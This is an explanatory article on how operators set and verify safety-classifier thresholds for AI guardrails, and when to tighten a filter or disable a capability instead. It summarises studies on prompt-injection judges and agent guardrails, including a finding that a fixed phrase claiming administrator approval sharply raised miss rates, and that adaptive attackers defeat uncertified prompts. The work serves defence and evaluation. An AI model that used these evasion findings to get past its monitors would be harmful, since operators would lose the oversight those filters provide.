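# Unverified safety thresholds in AI systems: disabling a capability or tightening its filter

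## Unverified thresholds and the three ways to respond

Many AI systems that serve the public run with a second piece of software between the user and the model. A *guardrail* is a check of this kind: it sits outside the model, inspects inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and can block, change or reroute them. Most guardrails contain a *classifier*, a smaller model that reads a piece of content and gives it a score. The operator chooses a *threshold*, the score at which the guardrail acts. A classifier together with its threshold and the action it triggers makes a *filter*. (The safety policies of large AI developers also use the word "threshold" for the level of model ability at which the policy demands stronger safeguards. That level is a *capability threshold*.)

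Whether a threshold stops what it should depends on how the classifier scores real traffic, and sometimes nobody can show that the threshold works. The operator can then *disable* the capability behind the filter, which makes it unavailable to everyone for any request. A milder response is to *tighten* the filter so that it lets less through. The operator can also move the capability to a *conservative setting*, a restricted mode between normal operation and disabling, such as a weaker model, a version for minors, or access for vetted users only. Each response rests on a different assumption, and the choice depends largely on which assumption the operator can defend.

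### From a score to an action

IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a filter in watsonx.ai, IBM's platform for working with language models. The classifier splits text into sentences and uses the words and their context to score how likely each sentence is to contain hate speech, abuse or profanity. Customers can set the filter's threshold anywhere from 0.0 to 1.0. If a sentence in the user's input reaches the threshold, the input isn't sent to the model and the user is told it was rejected. If a sentence in the model's output reaches it, the filter replaces that sentence with a notice about potentially harmful text. A sentence that scores 0.6 would be blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but allowed at 0.8.

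IBM calls threshold settings such as 0.1 or 0.2 safer because a low score is enough to trigger the filter, but warns that safe content may trigger it too. At 0.8 or 0.9, the filter may miss harmful content, but what it flags is more likely to be harmful. Setting the threshold to 1 turns the guardrail off, which is nearly the opposite of disabling a capability, because the model keeps answering and nothing checks it. A threshold of 0 would block every sentence, because every score reaches it.

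A filter can err by acting on harmless content, such as a purchasing request that names an industrial chemical (a *false positive*), or by letting harmful content through (a *false negative*, or miss). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors false alarms and missed detections, and shows that moving the threshold to reduce one increases the other. Its monitor scores how *safe* an output is and raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore tightens this filter but would loosen IBM's, so comparing two products' thresholds requires first checking whether each score measures safety or harm.

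The same tradeoff appears in *RISA* (2026), which tests a method for correcting a model's refusals. Raising the refusal threshold slightly reduced refusals of harmless prompts but could also reduce safety on harmful ones. Some operators accept this tradeoff and deliberately keep a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless content that the filter blocks to allow for its errors.

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field, and they come apart in practice. In the statistical sense, a classifier has well-calibrated scores if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) defines as

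$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The calculation sorts *N* predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin *b*, which holds *n_b* predictions, it takes the gap between the share of correct predictions and the average confidence. It then averages these gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. One guard model in that paper had a calibration error of 4.3%, and adjusting a single parameter reduced it to 1.5%.

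A classifier can separate unsafe from safe content well and still have unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found this in Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison. Qwen3Guard had substantially higher calibration error than the paper's own model and made more wrong predictions with over 90% confidence.

The second meaning is the one that matters to an operator. A threshold is *calibrated* if the operator knows its error rates in actual use and can show that they are within a stated limit. A classifier with inaccurate probabilities can have a calibrated threshold if somebody has measured what gets past it at that setting. Accurate probabilities on a test set are weak evidence about a threshold if real users write differently from the test set's authors. A threshold is *unverified* if evidence of its calibration is missing, out of date or drawn from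 different conditions. It may still be a good threshold, but the operator has no grounds for relying on it.

### Four situations to keep apart

People say that they "can't trust the filter" in at least four different situations, and the remedies differ.

The operator may already know from tests or incidents that the threshold produces too many errors. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which proposes a framework for responding to incidents with frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their day), records that OpenAI took its AI text classifier offline because of low accuracy. That classifier, a tool for recognising machine-written text, was itself the product rather than a safeguard on another capability, but an operator needs to make the same diagnosis. The operator can move a threshold that is merely in the wrong place, but moving it won't help if the classifier gives harmful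 and harmless content much the same scores.

A threshold may also be unverified because nobody has tested it for the use at hand. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for the filter in its Azure OpenAI Service, tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. A customer who skips this step is relying on a threshold from somebody else's application. Other thresholds have been only partly tested. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) evaluates a guardrail on 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and picks its best thresholds on those same prompts. The paper calls the values exploratory for this reason, since a threshold tends to look better on the examples used to select it than on new ones. Its main safety figure also counts harmful prompts that received an answer, without checking whether the answer was harmful, so repeating the measurement on new prompts would still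 not show how often the answers were harmful.

A sound test can also go out of date. The operator may have replaced the model or opened the service to new users, or attackers may have adopted new phrasing. IBM's guardrails detect harmful content in English only, so even an excellent test on English traffic would not show how the service performs once Spanish speakers arrive. Schirmer and colleagues' formal guarantee requires calibration examples from the same distribution as the traffic in deployment. Of the four situations, this is probably the easiest to overlook, because a test report exists and the threshold has not changed. *RISA* similarly warns that one hand-picked threshold cannot replace a threshold calibrated for each model.

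Finally, the check may produce no score because the classifier times out or returns an error. Microsoft advises developers to confirm that the filter's result contains no error object, which is separate from checking whether the filter flagged the text. Tightening the filter does not fix this fault, so the software needs a separate rule that either blocks the content when a check cannot finish (*fail closed*) or lets it through (*fail open*).

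Only the untested threshold and the outdated one are strictly unverified. The natural remedy for both is a better test, which statistical and formal methods can help provide. But testing requires time and examples, and the operator has to decide how to run the service in the meantime.

### What each response assumes

Suppose an operator tries every possible threshold and plots the share of harmful content the filter catches against the share of harmless content it blocks. The classifier determines the resulting curve, and the threshold only selects a point on it. Tightening the filter therefore reduces misses but increases false positives, at a rate that depends on the classifier. This tradeoff is attractive only if harmful content already scores higher than harmless content. If scores were unrelated to harm, a filter that caught 99% of harmful requests would also block 99% of harmless ones.

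Real classifiers fall between that extreme and perfect separation. In one experiment, Schirmer and colleagues monitored a language model for wrong solutions to mathematical problems, giving the same monitors two different signals. With a permitted false-alarm rate near 30%, monitors using a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using the generating model's own word-by-word confidence caught around half. In conversations where testers tried to provoke harmful replies, monitors using Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, never caught as many as 80% of them. On another dataset, monitors using a classifier fine-tuned for it caught nearly everything. All the thresholds were set by the same careful procedures, so the differences came from the signals, which tightening a threshold does not improve.

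A filter may also have no setting near the error rate the operator wants. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Of its scores, 99.8% were at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. When false positives were limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches. Other operators cannot change the threshold at all. IBM, for example, fixes the threshold of its filter for personal information at 0.8.

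*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) contrasts two ways of setting the threshold. The balanced threshold maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of harmful items caught) and specificity (the share of harmless items let through). The "pessimistic" threshold is set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the filter misses nothing in the dataset. This is about as cautious as a threshold can be while still using the score. However, it catches a new harmful request only if that request scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring known example. One oddly worded example with a very low score can also lower the threshold so far that the filter blocks harmless requests.

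Disabling a capability requires no trust in the score, but it does require a clear boundary around the capability. Some capabilities have one, such as image uploads, web browsing and running code. An operator can switch off image uploads without needing a classifier to decide what counts as an upload. *Deployment Corrections* lists several options of this type for developers, including limiting a model's use of outside tools, withdrawing customers' ability to retrain it, and removing the whole model from the market.

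"Help with breaking into computers" has no such clear boundary, because it shares most of its substance with ordinary programming and defensive security work. A system needs a classifier to recognise such help before refusing it, so the operator still relies on an unverified threshold. Training the model to refuse does not remove this difficulty. *Deployment Corrections* points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability. An operator who claims to have disabled a capability should be able to say which switch disabled it and whether it is still available through an older model or another interface.

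A conservative setting can spare users from losing the capability entirely, if the restricted mode is itself safe. The design of that mode also matters. A *fallback* answers a flagged request with a less capable model. This helps people whose harmless requests are flagged by mistake, but a harmful request that the filter misses still reaches the full model, so safety depends on the threshold as much as before. If the operator moves everyone to the weaker model, the missed requests go there too, and the threshold matters only to the extent that the weaker model is dangerous.

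Restricting access to vetted users makes safety depend on the vetting. In one hypothetical incident in *Deployment Corrections*, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters of a company's commercial model faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers but removes all access instead, because the attackers could use the leaked model to hack into the approved accounts.

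A restricted mode can be safe when its designers introduce it and stop being safe later. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may request a confirmation check before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company set up these checks out of caution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, requests piled up, and the delayed responses in some cases added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported more bluntly that the cars had stopped operating and blocked traffic. Asking before crossing is sensible for one car, but when a whole fleet does so during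 a blackout, safety also depends on the capacity to answer, which Waymo had not matched to the size of its fleet.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show which quantities drive the choice between tightening the filter and disabling the capability.

A service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful and 999,990 harmless. A tightened filter blocks 5% of the harmless requests, or 0.05 × 999,990 ≈ 50,000 a day. The operator believes it catches 99% of the harmful ones. If so, it misses 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days. Disabling the capability lets no harmful requests through but also leaves all 999,990 harmless ones unanswered.

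Compared with disabling the capability, tightening its filter saves about 950,000 harmless answers a day but lets through 0.1 harmful requests a day. The break-even point is therefore 950,000 ÷ 0.1 = 9.5 million harmless answers per harmful request. The operator should tighten the filter if letting through one harmful request does less damage than 9.5 million harmless answers are worth, and disable the capability if it does more.

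In general form, let *B* be the number of harmless requests and *H* the number of harmful ones, *f* the share of harmless requests blocked and *c* the share of harmful requests caught. Let *v* be the value of a harmless answer and *L* the loss from a miss. Tightening costs *fBv* + (1 − *c*)*HL* a day and disabling costs *Bv*, so tightening is the cheaper course when

$$\frac{L}{v} < \frac{B(1-f)}{H(1-c)}$$

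The right-hand side is simply the number of harmless requests the service answers for each harmful one that slips past.

Now suppose the belief about the catch rate was wrong, and the filter actually catches 60% of harmful requests and misses 4 a day. The break-even falls to 950,000 ÷ 4, or about 237,000, a fortieth of the earlier figure. Two more cases show how uneven the break-even's sensitivity is.

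| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Misses a day | Break-even: harmless answers per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 0.1 | about 9.5 million |
| 50% | 99% | 0.1 | about 5.0 million |
| 5% | 98% | 0.2 | about 4.75 million |
| 5% | 60% | 4 | about 237,000 |

A tenfold rise in false positives moves the break-even point about as far as a one-point fall in the catch rate, from 99% to 98%. Operators tend to hear about false positives because blocked users complain. Misses are much harder to find. At the 60% catch rate, they are 4 of the roughly 950,000 requests that passed, and the operator may never learn of them. The operator is therefore least likely to know the catch rate, which matters most to the decision.

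Uncertainty about the miss rate does not always affect which option is better. If one miss does as much harm as 100,000 harmless answers do good, tightening the filter is better whether its catch rate is 60% or 99%. If the figure is 20 million, disabling the capability is better at both rates. Between about 237,000 and 9.5 million, the better option depends on the catch rate. For example, an operator who puts the harm at one million harmless answers should tighten the filter if it catches 99% and disable the capability if it catches 60%. The switch comes at about 90.5%, so the operator needs only good evidence of whether the catch rate is above or below that point, not its exact value.

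The example overstates the benefit of disabling a capability by assuming that this stops every harmful request. It also counts the lost answers only as lost value, which is badly wrong for some systems.

### Fail-safe defaults, and the harm in switching off

Computer security has an old argument for refusing when in doubt. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in computers that set out eight design principles. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. Such a system denies access by default, and its protection scheme identifies the conditions for allowing it.

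They argued that the designers of a large system will fail to think through some of the objects they have to protect, and that a forgotten object is safer if access to it is denied by default. They also argued that this default makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they soon report it, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to admit someone it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

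The same asymmetry makes misses hard to see in the invented example. It also counts somewhat against filters in general, because a filter usually lets content through unless the classifier flags it as harmful. A list of vetted users or permitted uses is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Tightening a filter blocks more content, but anything it doesn't flag still passes.

But Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and their tutorial already contains part of the counter-argument. They list unauthorized denial of use among the possible security violations, alongside unauthorized release and modification of information. They also note that immediately withdrawing a person's access to a file may severely disrupt that person. Their default works well for stored information because refusing access normally leaves the information unchanged,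 but stopping a system that prevents harm while it runs can allow that harm to occur.

Engineers of physical systems have long dealt with this. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998) avoids the concept of "fail safe". According to its introduction, the concept may be of value where the ways of failing are well defined and the system is fairly simple, but it is inappropriate for the full range of complexity that the standard covers. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) keeps the term, but what it means depends on the machine. A robot vacuum cleaner reaches a safe state when someone switches it off, whereas a moving driverless vehicle may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes legal wording that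 similarly requires the "stop" button on a high-risk AI system to bring it to a halt "in a safe state".

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes that a shutdown procedure that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for many at once if the disruption is itself dangerous, and that any agents that miss the command may then act without the rest of the system around them. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo eventually paused its service. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Axios noted that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could themselves become a hazard.

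*Deployment Corrections* warns that shutting down a model that other businesses build on may, in certain industries, lead to loss of life or significant economic harm. The danger grows as customers become more dependent on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could have relied on them, so neither case is much of a guide to withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies use every day.

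Suppose, in the invented example, that one in every 100,000 harmless answers prevents an injury as serious as the damage from one miss. Disabling the service would then allow about 10 such injuries a day. The tightened filter, even at the 60% catch rate, would allow 4 harms through misses and about 0.5 through blocked harmless requests, for a total of about 4.5. Disabling the service to be safe would therefore result in more than twice as much harm as tightening the filter. Tightening is not always better, because the result depends on the one-in-100,000 figure. That figure needs evidence just as the catch rate does, since an operator could easily overstate it to keep a profitable service running.

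There is still a case for an off switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching off is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, but notes that the argument for it assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A shutdown plan therefore has to state what must stop, who can authorise the shutdown, and which functions must continue by independent means. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers work with safety-critical customers to prepare those means in advance, whether an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and require them in the contract.

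## How far a guardrail's threshold can be verified

The most direct way to verify a threshold is to send the filter content that somebody knows to be harmful and count what gets through. Suppose an operator runs *n* harmful requests and the filter catches them all. Its miss rate may still be above zero, because a filter that misses a share *p* of harmful requests has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of catching all *n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the operator can rule out any *p* for which that probability is below 5%. The largest value left is

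$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

300 tests without a miss support a claim that the guardrail's miss rate is below 1%, but nothing stronger. Supporting a claim that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a miss. One miss in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

How many tests are enough depends on the decision. In the invented example, the operator judged that one miss does as much harm as a million harmless answers do good, and needed to know only whether the filter caught more than about 90.5% of harmful requests. Thirty-one tests without a miss would support that. If a single miss could be catastrophic, the operator needs to show a far lower miss rate, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the reduction.

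This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the harmful requests the filter will receive in use. Both conditions are hard to meet. Thirty requests rephrased ten ways each make 300 tests, but if the classifier treats the rephrasings alike, they carry little more information than the original thirty. Finding tests in real traffic takes a lot of reading. At ten harmful requests per million, as in the invented example, reviewers would have to read about 30 million requests to find 300 harmful ones. Reading only the requests the filter flagged would be faster, but reviewers wouldn't find the harmful ones it missed. Testers therefore tend to write harmful requests themselves or borrow a public dataset, and they have to judge how closely those requests resemble real ones.

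Determined attackers deliberately send requests unlike those used to test the guardrail. A miss rate is an average over some population of requests, whereas an attacker looks for the particular requests that pass. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than that. Ordinary traffic also changes without any attack, as it did for a hospital sepsis alarm, discussed later, when the mix of patients shifted.

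### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

The 3/*n* bound checks a threshold that somebody has already chosen. *Distribution-free risk control* is a family of statistical methods that choose the threshold from labelled examples, so as to keep an error rate within a limit set in advance. "Distribution-free" means that the methods assume nothing about the shape of the classifier's scores, such as a bell curve. For a filter whose score measures harm, the simplest version limits misses as follows:

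1. The operator sets the highest acceptable miss rate, ε, for instance 5%.
2. Reviewers collect harmful examples like those expected in use, and the classifier scores them. Suppose there are 99.
3. For each possible threshold, the operator counts *k*, the number of these examples that would pass.
4. The operator takes the loosest threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no greater than ε. With 99 examples and a 5% limit, *k* can be at most 4.

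The 1 added to each count accounts for the next, unseen harmful request. If that request comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. A threshold that lets four of the 99 through lets the new request through only if it is among the five lowest-scoring of the 100, which has a 5% chance. This condition is called *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the examples arrived, including the new one, carries no information about their scores.

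The formula also sets a minimum sample size. Even with no misses, 1/(*n* + 1) must not exceed the limit, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 harmful examples. With only 18, the method returns a threshold that blocks everything, which in effect disables the capability even though the operator meant to tighten its filter.

The guarantee limits the average miss rate to 5% across the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate. A stricter version replaces the observed miss rate with an upper confidence bound, so that the limit holds for all but a small, preset share of possible sets. With an exact bound, a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 harmful examples instead of 19. Both versions control only the overall miss rate. If a tenth of harmful requests were in Spanish and the rest in English, a filter could miss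 40% of the Spanish requests and 1% of the English ones and still meet the 5% limit. Neither version limits the false positives that the chosen threshold produces.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions in their monitor, which checks a model's output as the model writes it. They compared the monitor's single fixed threshold with two forms of *e-valuator*, a more elaborate method that trains a separate estimator for each step of the output and updates a statistical test as the scores accumulate. In the math experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%, so the tests covered both rare and common failures.

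The simple method, a single threshold, kept its false-alarm rate within the limits, while one form of e-valuator exceeded them in the Mistral experiment when the limit was 5% or 10%. On the mathematical problems, the e-valuators caught somewhat more wrong solutions but caught them much later. The single threshold raised its alarms about halfway through a solution, and this earlier warning matters if the purpose is to stop bad output before a user reads it. In the tests on harmful content, an e-valuator caught the most cases in conversations where testers provoked a model, while the single threshold caught the most in a separate set of single exchanges.

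The main experiments, though, set the threshold to limit false alarms and did not control the catch rate, so they limit the wrong error for an operator worried about misses. Schirmer and colleagues limited misses only in a supplementary experiment on the mathematical problems. The limit held, but a strict limit caused many false alarms, especially for the model that was usually right. None of their experiments limits the rate at which *harmful* content gets past the monitor. They also acknowledge that a single fixed threshold does not account for any change in scores over the course of an output, and that the monitor inherits any vulnerability to attack in its classifier.

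### Certifying a judge that gives no score

Some guardrails have no threshold to adjust. An operator may use a general-purpose language model as a judge that answers only "block" or "allow", and many providers don't expose the probabilities behind the answer. The operator can then change only the judge's system prompt, the standing instructions that describe what to block. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) choose a prompt much as other methods choose a threshold, looking for the one that lets the most harmless content through while keeping the miss rate below a stated limit.

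Prompts are harder to search than thresholds because they have no order. Raising a threshold on a harm score can only let more through, but rewording an instruction could move the miss rate either way. The first of their two procedures generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and tests each on separate, held-out attacks. It keeps those whose upper confidence bound on the miss rate is within the limit, then picks the one that passes the most harmless content. Testing more prompts makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the procedure divides the permitted 10% chance of error equally among the 20, allowing 0.5% for each. Certifying a miss rate below 10% then takes at least 51 attacks with no misses, compared with 22 for a prompt tested alone. The separate data and the stricter standard address the problem that made the thresholds in the *Jev* evaluation only exploratory.

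In each round of the second procedure, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to pass more harmless content and the most promising uncertified prompt to block more attacks. The search could gradually fit its prompts to the held-out attacks used to test them. To prevent this, the procedure releases only restricted information about the results on those attacks and counts some of the releases toward a fixed limit. The search stops when it reaches that limit.

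Jawad and colleagues tried both procedures on two datasets of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker's instructions try to take control of a model, and on two datasets of leaked or private information. On one of the injection datasets, BIPIA, which hides the instructions in otherwise harmless material, the starting prompt missed 60% of attacks with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 38% with GPT-5.4 mini. The second procedure did much better:

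| Permitted miss rate | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless content passed | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless content passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on fresh test data, across all four datasets. The first procedure certified nothing in four of the twelve prompt-injection settings, while the second found a prompt in all twelve. Certifying nothing is still useful, because the operator learns before launch that none of the candidates met the limit.

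But these limits are too loose for a dangerous capability, which would require a guardrail certified to miss far fewer than one attack in ten. With GPT-4o mini, even the guardrail certified to the one-in-ten limit blocked 42% of harmless content. On the two information-leak datasets, the only limit tested was 30%. Certifying a stricter limit would require many more labelled attacks, for the same reason that the 3/*n* bound shrinks slowly.

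Jawad and colleagues also warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate. An operator who rents the judge from another company may be unable to prevent the last of these, since the company could replace the model. The certificate also doesn't cover attackers who adapt. In a separate experiment, attackers could submit up to 100 variations of each attack and succeeded if any one passed. Prompts from two ordinary optimisers, which aim for the best average performance, ended up missing 80% of attacks, one of them after only 40 variations. The prompt certified at 10% missed no more than 7%. Jawad and colleagues present this as encouraging evidence about one way of attacking. It doesn't guarantee similar results against others.

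### Checking a whole region of harmful content

All these methods generalise from a sample. *Formal verification* instead aims to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in some set. Ideally, it would prove that every harmful text scores above the guardrail's threshold, but nobody can write down the set of all harmful texts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* replaces that set with one a computer can handle.

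The paper studies classifiers that turn a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the last layer then turns into a score. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The method collects the representations of 10,000 toxic texts and draws a box around them, rotated to fit as tightly as possible. This box is the "harmful region". A second version first sorts the representations into clusters and draws a box around each cluster.

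The last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers and passes it through a sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The sigmoid always rises, so the lowest score in the box belongs to the point with the lowest weighted sum. Each number can vary within its own limits independently of the others, so the lowest sum comes from minimising each term separately: take the lower limit *l* where the weight is positive and the upper limit *u* where it is negative. That gives

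$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b$$

If this point scores above the threshold, so does every point in the box. Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and *b* = 0, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first and from 0 to 1.5 in the second. The worst point is (1, 1.5), where the weighted sum is 0.5 and the score is about 0.62. The whole box is safe at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8, because the worst point scores below 0.8. The calculation is exact and takes a single pass through the weights, even for a large model.

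The paper applies this check to three toxicity classifiers that its authors trained, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three had holes at both the balanced and pessimistic thresholds, whether the check used one box or several.

The proof alone doesn't show that a hole lets any real harmful text through. A box drawn around scattered points contains a lot of empty space, so there may be no text whose representation falls in the hole, and no one can turn a point in the hole back into words to check. Some of the texts in the box may also be harmless. GPT-2's single box captured 83% of the toxic texts held back for testing but also many of the harmless ones, and Llama's captured only 23% of the toxic ones.

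In a simpler test reported in the paper, several of the original 10,000 toxic texts scored far below the classifiers' thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against pessimistic thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. So real toxic texts do get past all three classifiers, and the proof wasn't needed to show this. A single box drawn around all 10,000 texts contains the ones that score too low, so it was bound to have a hole. An operator with the same texts could have learned more by sorting them by score, including how many were missed and what they had in common. One of the paper's two examples pairs a user's list of sexist remarks with an innocuous reply about news articles, so the classifier overlooked the user's text in that case.

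The case also illustrates the 3/*n* bound. The pessimistic thresholds were chosen to miss none of the 100 harmful texts in a test. A hundred tests without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 3%, even when nobody has used those tests to choose the threshold. Misses appeared in a larger test of 10,000 texts. Llama's classifier had looked almost perfect on the smaller test, where it caught every harmful text and 98.5% of all its verdicts were correct.

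Instead of boxes, the paper also fits bell-shaped distributions to the representations and calculates the share of each distribution that lies above the threshold. At the balanced threshold, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The pessimistic threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, to the nearest percentage point, but its precision and recall in the smaller test imply that false positives rose from about 6 to 59 in every 100 harmless texts. These percentages for the distributions are only as accurate as the fit. For Llama, the method had to ignore correlations between the numbers in each representation, because there were too many numbers to estimate the correlations from the available data.

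Formal verification is therefore most informative when it succeeds. Certifying a box would prove that nothing inside it scores below the threshold, including texts nobody has thought of. But the proof would cover only the last layer and the kinds of harm in the original sample, so a box built from toxic remarks provides no evidence about instructions for making a weapon.

### From one kind of harm to another

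The last problem is easiest to measure in *agents*, AI systems that act through tools such as email and payments. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, sets out which rules a guardrail can enforce on an agent before it acts. Some rules need no classifier. Software can enforce a daily limit on transfers to one recipient by adding up amounts, and it can enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access" by recording one event. It can enforce both rules exactly, as long as the data it reads are correct. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers needs a classifier to judge whether a message contains personal information, and that judgement can be wrong. An operator can therefore reduce the problem of unverified thresholds by rewriting as many rules as possible so that they need no classifier.

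For the remaining rules, Ray tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, which belongs to the same family as the classifier Schirmer and colleagues used on conversations. On a hand-picked set of tool calls, it missed 15% of the violations and blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a public test of whether attackers can hijack an agent, it missed 46% of the malicious instructions and blocked 10% of the legitimate ones. The miss rate was about three times as high on AgentDojo, even though the filter and its settings were the same. False positives rose by only one percentage point, so an operator who watched only those would have noticed little change.

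Both tests were small. The first set had 60 tool calls, including permitted ones, and the second had 35 malicious instructions, of which the filter missed 16. Given sampling error alone, the true miss rate on the second set could be anywhere from roughly 29% to 63%. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the classifier, because Ray presented the AgentDojo instructions as bare text, with no sign of whether they came from the user or from a web page the agent had read. An instruction to send money can be legitimate if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a web page. In another of Ray's experiments, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters was given pairs of identical actions along with the source of each instruction, and it rated the unauthorised action as riskier in about 94% of pairs. Missing context may therefore explain part of the classifier's 46% miss rate.

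Ray's explanation is that a classifier built around categories of harmful content transfers only partly to detecting violations of an agent's rules. Whatever the causes, a good result on toxic speech or violent content is no reason to trust the same filter against hijacked payments. An operator who adds a tool to a chatbot needs a new test even if the filter hasn't changed.

That new test can be hard to pass. Ray applied the calibration method described above to 23 judge models on the AgentDojo instructions. With a 5% limit on misses, every model blocked everything, because the method needs 19 examples and half of the 35 malicious instructions is fewer than that. At a 10% limit, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of legitimate ones.

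### Attackers, agents that adapt, and stacked filters

An agent may take many actions in one session, and a single miss may cause harm. The simplest way to keep the chance of an unsafe session below δ over *H* actions is to limit the chance of a miss to δ/*H* per action. A 10% limit over 20 actions becomes 0.5% per action, which requires at least 199 harmful examples.

An attacker who can change what the classifier reads weakens this guarantee. Ray's bound on the chance of an unsafe session is

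$$\min\{1,\; \delta + H\bar{\eta}\}$$

where *η̄* is the largest increase in the miss rate that the attacker can cause at any threshold. With the 10% limit and 20 actions, an increase of only three percentage points raises the bound from 10% to 70%. The increases in practice can be far larger. When Ray added a short, fixed phrase claiming an administrator's approval to the malicious instructions, the miss rate of eight of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% to missing 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive, and for two of them, both Claude models, the measured miss rate actually fell.

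In principle the operator can restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter limit that leaves room for the attack. But this requires knowing the worst attack available to the attacker. The guarantee needs an upper bound on the increase an attack can cause, and trying attacks gives only a lower bound. Anthropic's safety margin in a cybersecurity filter, discussed later, follows a similar idea to the stricter limit, but without the proof.

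A filter can change which actions an agent attempts, because an agent that is refused may try something else. Miss rates measured on a fixed list of actions do not capture this effect. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo sessions with and without a strict filter on its tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the filter blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks completed dropped from 25% to 18%. Ray then reran part of the test and compared matched sessions. The filter had prevented 34 attacks, but five others had succeeded only when it was in place, which Ray attributes to blocked calls redirecting the agent. A second, lighter filter prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was in place.

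Operators often respond to doubts about one filter by adding another. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.01%. But filters that share training data or an underlying model tend to fail on the same requests. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, works out the consequence for a simple model in which a common cause defeats every filter with probability *γ*, and the filters are otherwise independent with miss rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on. The chance that all of them miss is then at most

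$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2\cdots$$

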